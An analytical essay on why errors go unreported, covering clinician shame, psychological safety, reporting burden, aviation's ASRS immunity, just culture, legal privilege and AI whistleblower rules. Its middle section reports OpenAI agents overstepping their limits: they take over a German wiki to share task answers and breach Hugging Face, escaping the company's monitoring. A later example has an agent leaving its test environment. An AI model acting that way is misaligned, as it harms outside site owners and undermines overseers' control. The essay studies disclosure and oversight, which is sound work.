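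The variation comes partly from differing definitions. Scott and colleagues required that the event had traumatised the worker, whereas Vanhaecht and colleagues ask only that it had a negative impact, which would include almost any conscientious person. Low response rates are another problem. *The second victim phenomenon in Japan*, a 2026 survey, went to 18,266 people and received 884 usable answers (4.8%), and people who had suffered after an incident may have been more likely to reply. Not all of this distress is shame. Of the 41 texts that da Silva and colleagues reviewed, 27 mentioned guilt and 18 mentioned shame.

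Silence may in turn make shame worse by hiding how common errors and accusations are. In *Report on a Formalized Case-Based Peer Support Program to Improve Physician Well-being*, Willis, McCarty and colleagues (2025) surveyed emergency physicians in one New York department. Of the 62 who answered, 35 had been named in a malpractice lawsuit. When the researchers presented the results, many physicians were surprised and reassured to learn how many colleagues had also been sued.

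### The objection to calling clinicians victims

Many patients and families dislike the term "second victim". Four patient advocates who each lost a parent or child after failures in medical care argue against it in *Abandon the term “second victim”* (Clarkson, Haskell and colleagues, 2019). They support help for distressed staff, but object that "victim" implies something happened to a person who bears no responsibility for it. They say the word encourages hospitals to see harm as bad luck rather than something they could have prevented. They also argue that it has drawn attention away from harmed patients and their families, for whom there is still little research or support.

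If the first part of this objection is right, the label could make people less likely to report. A nurse who comes to see an overdose as a misfortune that happened to both her and the patient has less reason to report it, and her manager has less reason to look for the cause.

Lawton, Johnson and colleagues defend the term, but accept in *Supporting doctors who make mistakes* (2019) that it may seem "abhorrent" to bereaved families and that health systems often fail those families. Lawton, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Why this patient safety advocate argues it's time to stop using 'second victim'*, says she and her colleagues have seldom met a health professional who did not punish themselves for an error that harmed a patient. On this view, clinicians who call themselves victims are not excusing themselves. Vanhaecht and colleagues add that most incidents result largely from flawed systems,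 and that their definition excludes reckless and malicious staff. However, Wu co-wrote their paper. Academics and health professionals produced the definition, and the panel that settled it included no patient group.

The reply is convincing about distress but less so about responsibility. A badly designed drug cabinet may explain why a nurse picked up the wrong vial, but the nurse still has a duty to tell someone. As a compromise, Wu, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of adverse events on clinicians*, suggest keeping the term for managers and policymakers, because it is memorable and conveys urgency, and using other words in support programmes for staff. The dispute has produced little evidence on whether the label affects whether people report.

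### Why better-led hospital teams recorded more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, tested whether better-run hospital teams made fewer drug errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports her study of eight units in two hospitals. Over six months, nurse investigators collected errors from patient charts and conversations with staff, while Edmondson surveyed the units about leadership and teamwork. Contrary to her expectation, the units with better leadership and closer working relationships had higher recorded error rates.

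Edmondson suspected that these units were more willing to talk about errors, rather than making more of them. To check, she sent in a research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results. He interviewed and observed the staff, then ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. Nurses in some units described mistakes as a normal risk of the work, while nurses in others expected managers to treat them as culprits or children. Edmondson later called what the open units had *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that admitting a mistake will not be held against you.

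The assistant's independent ranking makes her reading plausible, but with only eight units, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even an observed correlation of 0.75 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.95. The better-led units might also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would have created more chances for error.

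Later studies used larger samples. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that members of psychologically safe teams were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help. Hannes Leroy and colleagues tested the hospital finding more directly in *Behavioral Integrity for Safety, Priority of Safety, Psychological Safety, and Patient Safety* (2012), a survey of 54 nursing teams. Teams with more psychological safety reported more treatment errors to their head nurse, whereas teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer. These results fit the idea that psychological safety makes people more candid and that attention to safety reduces mistakes. However, the researchers measured psychological safety without changing it, so it may not have caused the difference in reporting.

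These studies also don't isolate the effect of shame. A mistake can be "held against" someone by ridiculing them or by firing them, and a team whose members expect neither will score well on psychological safety. The studies do suggest that an immediate manager can make mistakes easier to admit, even where the hospital's formal rules stay the same.

### Distress and concealment among people who work with AI

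Research on distress in AI work has concentrated on disturbing content. Sachin Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming can harm testers' mental health because they must pose as malicious users and draw out harmful replies. They compare the work with that of actors, content moderators and conflict photographers. The comparison gives good reason for concern, but it does not measure how many red-teamers suffer.

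Distress of this kind is different from shame at having caused a failure. A red-teamer who gets a model to produce something horrifying has done the job well and has good reason to report it. Shame is more likely in a red-teamer who passed a model as safe and later learned that users had found a serious flaw. A company could protect its testers from traumatic material without making it easier for them to admit that they missed a flaw.

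Evidence on concealment comes mostly from ordinary workplaces. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden their use of it or presented its output as their own, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of it. These were separate questions, so the answers don't show how many of the mistakes people hid. But employees who have hidden their use of an AI tool can hardly report its failure without revealing that they used it.

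Reputation explains some of this concealment. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. Compared with people who imagined using a conventional tool at work, those who imagined using an AI tool expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell managers and colleagues about it. Other participants did judge AI users more harshly. The experiments support the general claim that people hide things that make them look incompetent, but they are weaker evidence about AI companies, whose engineers have little reason to be embarrassed about using AI.

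There seems to be no direct evidence, such as a published survey, of how often the engineers who build these systems feel shame after an incident, or whether it stops them from reporting the incident internally. They may feel less shame than clinicians do, because many people contribute to a model and its builders rarely meet anyone it harms. But they may feel more if their reputation among colleagues depends heavily on technical skill. A questionnaire about fear of punishment could also ask engineers how they felt after their most recent failure, but it would need to reach people whose employers never learned of the failure.

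## The view that organisations make silence the easier choice

An engineer who feels neither fear nor shame may still not report a failure if the report would take an hour, nobody would answer it, and fixing the fault would delay a release. The company may also stay quiet, because disclosure can lead to lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and lost customers, while an incident that nobody outside hears about may do it no harm. On this view, what an organisation does with the information it receives matters more than the courage of the people who provide it, so the public might learn of few of an AI company's failures even if all its engineers were brave and honest.

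### Long forms and no reply

In the review by Archer and colleagues, the reporting process was the second most mentioned barrier, after fear, with 110 of 748 mentions (15%). The share is about 12% without the complaints about anonymity and confidentiality, which may be about fear instead.

Hospital staff in Kuwait complained about the reporting process more often than about punishment. Alsaleh, Alsaeed and colleagues surveyed 208 nurses, physicians and pharmacists at four government hospitals in February 2020 (*Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 2021). Almost all (98.6%) said their hospital had a system for reporting medication errors, nearly always on paper, but 77.4% had not filed a report in the past year.

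| Barrier to reporting | Staff who named it | Share of 208 |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback after a report | 65 | 31.3% |
| Long and complex forms | 63 | 30.3% |
| Fear of punishment | 39 | 18.8% |

The shares of staff who named feedback and fear differ by 12.5 percentage points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 22 points even if nobody named both, the assumption that gives the widest margin of error. Other answers suggest why staff wanted feedback. Of the 129 who described what followed a report, 20 did not know or had not followed it up, and only one mentioned an investigation.

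The sample is weaker than the paper's response rate of 96.7% suggests. The researchers approached 470 people, but 255 declined, some for lack of time, and only 44% took part. People too busy for a questionnaire are probably too busy for an incident form as well, so the survey may understate the burden of the forms. But only 21% of respondents said they had ever been involved in a medication error, so many of those who filed no reports may have had no errors of their own to report. People may also find it as comfortable to blame their silence on a lack of feedback as on fear.

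Nurses say they report near misses less readily than serious errors, and effort explains this better than fear does. A near miss can take as long to write up as a serious error, but a nurse may expect the report to do less good. In the rule for when a person reports, R stays about the same while B falls.

### How ignored reports teach people to stop

Suppose that an engineer's only reason to report faults is the hope that somebody will fix them. She values a fix at V, thinks managers will act with probability p, and loses R in time. She reports when

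p × V > R

She estimates p from what happened to earlier reports. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, gives p = (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of reports so far and s is the number that led to action. If V = 10 and R = 2 (invented values) and managers never act, her estimates fall as follows.

| Reports ignored so far | p | p × V | Does she report the next fault? |
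|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 1/5 | 2 | No |

After the third ignored report she stops, so she no longer learns how her managers respond to reports. Her estimate stays at 1/5 even if a better manager takes over. Colleagues who hear about her three ignored reports can treat them as evidence too, so a new employee may give up without ever filing one. People who care more about the fault keep reporting for longer. If V were 30, she would stop only after 13 ignored reports.

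If managers repair the fault but never tell the engineer, she will conclude that her report achieved nothing. Lack of feedback can therefore discourage people as much as inaction does, and a short reply may be one of the easiest ways to keep reports coming. The Kuwaiti survey is consistent with this reasoning but cannot confirm it. Alsaleh and colleagues asked staff what discouraged them from reporting, but did not test whether replies from hospitals would bring in more reports.

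### The German wiki

The clearest recent example of a company's silence began on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when OpenAI's agents first posted there on 24 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used it as a message board to share answers to tasks OpenAI had set them. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages. On 21 June, somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the site, and the posting stopped the next day.

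Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits to the wiki, while SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 there and about 18,000 including posts on several other sites. If the 17,000 figure is right, the agents averaged more than 550 posts a day for a month.

In July, other OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July in that breach. The review, published on 26 August, therefore did not cover the wiki.

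Two outsiders found the posts at about the same time while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher. Nobody had tipped them off, according to Stan (2026) in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*.

Reuters broke the story on 4 September, in a report carried by Geo News as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that it could not comment meaningfully on the research because Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it in advance. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged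 the "wiki incident" in a post on X.

It is unclear how long OpenAI's leaders had known. The visits from its network suggest that somebody there knew by 21 June, 75 days before the Reuters story, but an engineer could have looked at the site without telling an executive. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, points out that OpenAI's post did not give a date. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company gave no immediate answer when Reuters asked why it had waited.

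On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had been open with a regulator while saying nothing to the public, and if it arrived later, the press may have prompted it. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

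### Misalignment or security breach

OpenAI's explanation is that it put the two incidents in different categories. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, followed a conventional response process and, by its own account, made the breach public the next day. It treated the wiki as misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote, as quoted by SiliconANGLE. It shared such findings in research publications and in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks.

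Whether a company treats an incident as a security breach or a research finding affects who hears about it and when. A company that declares a security breach normally has people assigned to respond, others it must notify and deadlines to meet. A research finding goes to researchers, who may wait to disclose it until they understand it or have a paper to publish. An employee who discovered the wiki posts could have told the right research team, and the public would still have heard nothing, even if nobody had decided to hide anything.

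The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reports under the code also go to regulators, not to the public. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not have covered the episode. OpenAI was therefore largely right that no clear standard existed.

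OpenAI had also published research on similar misbehaviour by its internal coding agents. Stan argues that this is part of the problem, because the company describes categories of risk but withholds particular cases. OpenAI had conceded much of this two days before Stan's article, when it said in its post on X that it was "past time" for standards on sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*).

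Still, the category may not explain everything. The agents had filled a stranger's website, and a moderator had to clean it up, so the effects had already spread beyond the laboratory. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' tampering amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Four people also told Reuters that investigators who wanted to look more widely met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, although OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

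The chance of discovery could also explain the difference in treatment. A company can apply the same rule as an individual, without the terms for shame and guilt, which it doesn't feel. Suppose disclosure would cost OpenAI R = 30 in lawsuits and lost customers and bring B = 5 in goodwill, while the penalty for being caught in concealment is S = 60. If d is the chance of discovery, disclosure is the better choice when B + dS is greater than R. Hugging Face is a technology company that was likely to notice a break-in, so d might be 0.95, which makes B + dS 62 and favours disclosure. Few people would have looked at a dormant German wiki, so d might be 0.1, which makes B + dS 11 and favours silence. These figures are invented, but they produce the same difference in treatment without any confusion about categories.

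OpenAI's next disclosures do not settle which explanation is right. On 16 September, the company disclosed six more incidents and a new procedure for reporting them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to the previous October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the last six months, so the company may not have noticed the October incident until much later. The release of six incidents at once suggests that the lack of a process had delayed their disclosure.

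But the chance of discovery had risen too. By 10 September, volunteers were searching the web for traces of agents, and the researchers had added ten more sites to their report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the volunteers' finds were small, and nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to a particular company. Even so, if the search raised d from 0.1 to 0.5 in the invented example, B + dS would rise to 35 and disclosure would become the better choice. A better test would be whether OpenAI keeps disclosing incidents that outsiders are unlikely to find.

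### Warnings and release dates

The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach emailed their warnings to top executives. The New York Times saw the emails and described them in an article also published by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards.

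OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said it acts promptly when outside researchers report security flaws, although some of those researchers told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded them. He accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. His reply appears most fully in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article.

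"Ignored" may be slightly unfair to the executives, who answered the emails and gave a reason. The warning also looks better in hindsight, because journalists wrote about it after the breach and nobody has published a count of the other warnings executives received that came to nothing. A company that postponed a release for every warning might never release anything. However, these employees were worried about monitoring, which a company can improve without cancelling a release. Nobody knows whether closer monitoring would have prevented the breach.

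Release dates can discourage executives from acting on warnings and employees from giving them. If an executive delays a release, people will notice the missed date but may never see that the delay prevented an incident. An employee knows that a serious warning could stop a launch colleagues have spent months preparing, which is a good reason to hope the problem is minor, even without any threat of punishment.

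Similar complaints at OpenAI go back years. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said some employees had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI revealed in October 2026 that someone had hidden a recorder in a meeting room used by its executives.

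Some staff were raising concerns before late 2022 and others were still doing so in 2026, although staff should gradually have given up if ignored warnings silence people. Perhaps they cared enough to continue despite poor odds, like the engineer with V = 30. New employees who had not heard about the earlier warnings may also have replaced colleagues who had stopped trying. Journalists hear mainly from people who spoke up, so anyone who stayed silent after learning of the executives' reply would have left no email for the Times to read. Although the reports show that warnings failed to change decisions, we can't tell from them how many later warnings were never sent.

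### Why the view fits companies better than individuals

The organisational view is most convincing as an explanation of the gap between what a company knows and what it publishes. In the wiki case, some people inside OpenAI evidently knew, and some investigators reportedly wanted to look further. But other people decided what to disclose, and they had to consider lawsuits, regulators and a crisis already under way. If the engineers had been braver, one of them might have gone public, but the people deciding would still have had the same things to consider.

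The view is much less convincing as an explanation of why an engineer never tells a manager. A conversation takes a few minutes and needs no form. Suppose the effort is only R = 0.1, with V still at 10. By the rule used earlier, she should keep speaking up until managers have ignored her 98 times. If she falls silent after two or three attempts, or never speaks at all, wasted effort doesn't fully explain her silence. Either something else makes the conversation harder, such as fear of her manager's reaction or shame about her mistake, or she never realised there was anything to report. The company's legal and commercial risks explain little of her silence, since she bears little of that risk herself.

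The explanations overlap, though. A manager with a launch date to meet may resent an engineer who threatens it, and the engineer's reluctance to speak then comes partly from fear and partly from how the company sets its deadlines. Asking her whether fear or release pressure kept her quiet would make her choose between two descriptions of the same thing.

Organisations also influence what their staff recognise as reportable. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* gives employees a formal way to report misconduct, and its examples include bypassing access controls and leaking confidential information. When an agent posts on a stranger's wiki, it isn't obvious that anyone has committed misconduct, so an engineer could read those examples and still not think to report it. If staff at AI companies fail to recognise reportable events as often as hospital staff seem to, clearer definitions might lead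 to more internal reports than shorter forms would. That would support a modest version of the organisational view, in which companies cause silence more by failing to say what they want reported than by discouraging reports.

Individual courage still played some part in the wiki case. Von Arx and Slade Byrd could read the agents' posts, but the posts could not show what OpenAI's officials knew or whether investigators had met resistance. Reuters learned those things from people who were willing to talk anonymously.

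## Whether protecting the person who reports brings in more reports

If fear keeps people quiet, protecting them should bring in more reports. The US aviation regulator first tried this in 1968, and several countries have since done the same for hospital staff. The results support protection in general, but they are weak evidence that immunity from punishment, the part people usually credit, increases reporting. Most rules for AI whistleblowers offer a different kind of protection, which does little for people who report their own mistakes.

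### Four dangers and four protections

A person who admits a mistake may face punishment, exposure to colleagues or the public, a lawsuit, and retaliation from an employer who wanted the mistake kept quiet. Each of these risks calls for a separate protection.

| Protection | What it removes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The penalty for the mistake | Colleagues find out, or a victim sues |
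| Confidentiality | The link between the report and a name | Somebody else reveals the same mistake |
| Reporting privilege | Use of the report as evidence in a lawsuit | A lawyer proves the same facts from other records |
| Protection from retaliation | Punishment for having reported | Punishment for the mistake |

Suppose an engineer accidentally switches off a network filter, an AI agent gets out of its test environment, and the engineer tells a manager. A law against retaliation forbids the company to fire the engineer for telling the manager, but not for switching off the filter. An employee who reports a colleague's fraud has done nothing wrong and mainly needs protection from retaliation. Someone who reports their own mistake also needs immunity, or a recipient who will keep their name secret.

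### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines' pilots, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, launched a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

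The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the current process:

1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a form. One strip of the form carries the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts screen the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. For any other report, an analyst may telephone the sender to clarify what happened.
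4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the sender as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, and it deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. Analysts send warnings about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, and add selected reports to a public database.
6. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding against the sender. But it imposes no fine and does not suspend the sender's licence if the sender meets the conditions for a waiver.

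The waiver has four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the report itself as evidence for a penalty, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. According to NASA, its analysts may not work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

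The waiver excludes accidents, which is a large gap because in aviation the term covers deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage. The waiver therefore applies mostly to near misses and rule breaches that hurt nobody. A hospital scheme on the same terms would protect a nurse who nearly gave the wrong dose but not one whose overdose killed the patient. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline the pilot if it finds out.

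### What the waiver is worth to a pilot

In the rule for when a person reports, confidentiality lowers R, what a pilot expects to lose by reporting, because the FAA never learns who sent the form. The waiver raises S, the extra penalty for silence, because a pilot who did not file must pay the fine or have their licence suspended.

Suppose S is 60 and R, the time it takes to file the form, is 1. If there is a 10% chance that the FAA will hear of the violation anyway, d × S is 6, which is more than R, so the pilot files. If nobody else noticed, d might be 1%, which makes d × S only 0.6, and the waiver alone is no reason to file. The waiver is therefore most valuable for mistakes that other people witnessed. To report a mistake nobody else saw, the pilot needs another motive, such as wanting to warn others, and confidentiality keeps the risk of acting on that motive low.

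Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter controlled airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. He briefly crossed a corner of the airspace and filed a report. Controllers watch such airspace on radar, so he had good reason to expect someone had noticed.

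Some pilots filed reports to secure the waiver in case they had broken a rule. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, complained that at least one airline was handing its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. The complaint appears in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal article on whether immunity was vital to the system. A report filed for self-protection can still contain a useful warning, but such reports make the total number filed a poor measure of pilots' candour.

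### Whether immunity caused the reports

ASRS began with about 400 reports a month and received 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. By April 2026 its total had passed 2.3 million. These figures show that people use the system, but many things besides immunity affect how many reports it receives. Intake fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 reports to 65,656, although the terms of the waiver had not changed, most likely because the pandemic had grounded many flights. Intake has also grown because people can now file online and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their own internal systems.

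Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in reporting. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a paper for the US Congress, says that the FAA used to count a near collision only after an inspector had investigated it, and that some field reports never reached headquarters. When the FAA corrected its figures, the count for 1984 rose from 299 to 589 because it now included reports that pilots had already filed.

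A better test is to compare reporting before and after a rule change, and US aviation made three such changes in the 1970s.

Starting in 1968, the FAA gave immunity to pilots who reported near collisions. According to Eisenbraun, reports fell so sharply when the FAA withdrew the immunity that it abandoned the scheme, as we would expect if fear of punishment discourages reporting. But he gives no figures, and his source was 1979 testimony to Congress from aviation groups that were fighting to keep immunity under ASRS. He also writes that the FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year. According to the FAA's official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the immunity lasted four years and ended because the agency had enough data.

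The second change was the move to NASA in 1976, after which reports rose about tenfold, according to the same testimony. Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008) shows that the FAA's own programme had already offered immunity in 1975, so immunity can't explain most of the rise. The main difference was who received the reports. Many pilots and controllers distrusted the FAA, which they believed had manipulated or left out data from the earlier study of near collisions. But the 1976 waiver was also broader, since one report protected everyone involved in the incident. Aviation associations had mostly opposed the FAA's programme but agreed to recommend NASA's to their members, which probably helped as well.

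The third change came in 1979, when Bond tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. They compromised on roughly the present terms, under which a report protects only the person who files it, and a person with a recent violation cannot get the waiver. The number of reports later grew enormously under these narrower terms, so broad immunity was evidently not essential. However, Eisenbraun foresaw that the change might increase the number of reports, because a pilot could no longer rely on a colleague's report and had to file one too.

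The waiver also mattered to few reporters in practice. In a study of about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978, NASA held a matching report for only 175. The other people who filed reports faced no FAA case. But pilots don't know in advance which mistakes the FAA will hear about, so the promise of immunity may reassure many people who never use it. Still, the 1976 change suggests that an independent recipient matters at least as much as immunity.

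### Protection laws in Denmark, the EU and American hospitals

After a 2001 Danish law protected air traffic controllers who reported, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an industry group, the Global Aviation Information Network. Controllers had feared prosecution, and they had also feared newspaper coverage because journalists could obtain their reports under freedom-of-information law. The new law made reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except for accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by drugs or alcohol.

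A sixtyfold rise is too large to be explained by chance or heavier traffic. But the law made reporting compulsory at the same time, and the air traffic service campaigned for its staff to use the new system. Many of the additional reports were probably about minor events that nobody had recorded before. The case is good evidence that these measures together increased reporting, but it can't show how much immunity contributed.

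Denmark extended the approach to hospitals in January 2004. Its Patient Safety Act required health staff to report adverse events and barred employers, health regulators and courts from punishing them as a result of the report. The authorities can still act on a patient's complaint about the same event. Hospitals sent the national authority about 5,700 reports in the first year. There is no earlier figure to compare this with because no national system had existed before, and later totals include reports from care homes, pharmacies and patients' families, which were added as the scheme expanded.

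The European Union adopted similar rules for aviation in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It defines *just culture* as one that does not punish front-line staff for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Governments may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach they learned of only from a report, although national criminal law takes precedence. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report either, unless the conduct was wilful or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk. This goes further than ASRS, because it restrains employers as well as the regulator. The regulation also requires many staff to report, so a rise in reports after 2015 would be hard to interpret for the same reason as the Danish one.

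Just culture depends on somebody deciding whether an action falls on the acceptable or unacceptable side of the line. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, argued in *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?* (2009) that this decision matters more to staff than the wording of the definition. An engineer who knows that a manager will judge the mistake afterwards, knowing its outcome, can't be sure of leniency. The ASRS conditions leave less to judgement because a pilot can check the ten-day limit and the five-year record alone, but somebody still has to decide whether the violation was inadvertent.

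American hospitals have a different kind of protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them send information about errors to patient safety organisations, specialised bodies that analyse reports from many hospitals. The Act makes that information confidential and largely keeps it out of lawsuits. This protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so a patient who sues can still prove what happened, and Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that it doesn't cover records that state law requires hospitals to keep. The Act also forbids hospitals to punish an employee for reporting in good faith, but it doesn't stop them from punishing the employee for the error itself.

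The evidence that the Act increased reporting is poor. In a 2019 study by the federal health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. That doesn't show whether staff reported events they would otherwise have kept quiet about. Hospitals did capture a larger share of harmful events in the inspector general's review of October 2018 discharges than in its review of October 2008 discharges, just before the detailed rules under the Act took effect. But much of that gain may reflect better detection, which a change in staff's legal risk would not explain.

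### How privilege can prevent learning

Privilege may also encourage people to share information but then stop others from using it. The best evidence comes from investigations of cyberattacks. US law has no general privilege for these investigations, so companies rely on the protections for legal advice and for documents prepared for litigation. To claim those protections, a company usually has its lawyers hire and direct the technical investigators, so that the findings look like part of preparing a legal defence.

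Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who inside the company could read the findings, and increasingly asked for no written report. Some preferred investigators who did not already work for the company, because a court was less likely to treat their work as routine business, but those investigators knew less about the company's network.

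A court decision helps explain this caution. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant to customers who were suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant and would probably have commissioned a similar report without a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that the bank should have shared the report less, even though organisations learn from such reports by sharing them widely.

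The researchers did not study a random sample of breaches, so the interviews can't show how often this happens. The mechanism they describe would also apply to AI companies, which have no special privilege for incident reports either. An engineer's frank account of a failure could become evidence against the company, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the account short or oral, and very few people may ever hear it.

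Schwarcz and his colleagues propose protecting investigations through a separate rule that would keep them confidential whether or not a lawyer directed them. The privilege in the 2005 Act is similar because it depends on the purpose of improving safety, not on preparing for a lawsuit. A reporting privilege for AI would probably do less damage if it worked the same way and required the recipient to publish lessons without names, as NASA does.

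### What protects people inside AI companies

No US federal law specifically protects AI employees who report safety problems. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It went to committee, and there is no sign that Congress has enacted it. California and the EU have rules in force, and some companies have their own policies.

| Rule or policy | Who can use it | Main subjects | Protected recipients |
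|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of developers of the largest models who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Breaches of law | Government bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
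| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, dangers and breaches of law | Regulators, Congress, managers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer, authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| OpenAI's policy of January 2026 | Anyone who works for OpenAI | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Internal channels and authorities |

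SB 53 narrowly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who told the Attorney General about agents posting on a German wiki would probably have to rely on a suspected breach of law for protection instead. Neither California law protects someone who takes a concern to a private evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. SB 53 does require the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which may help people who stop reporting because nobody replies.

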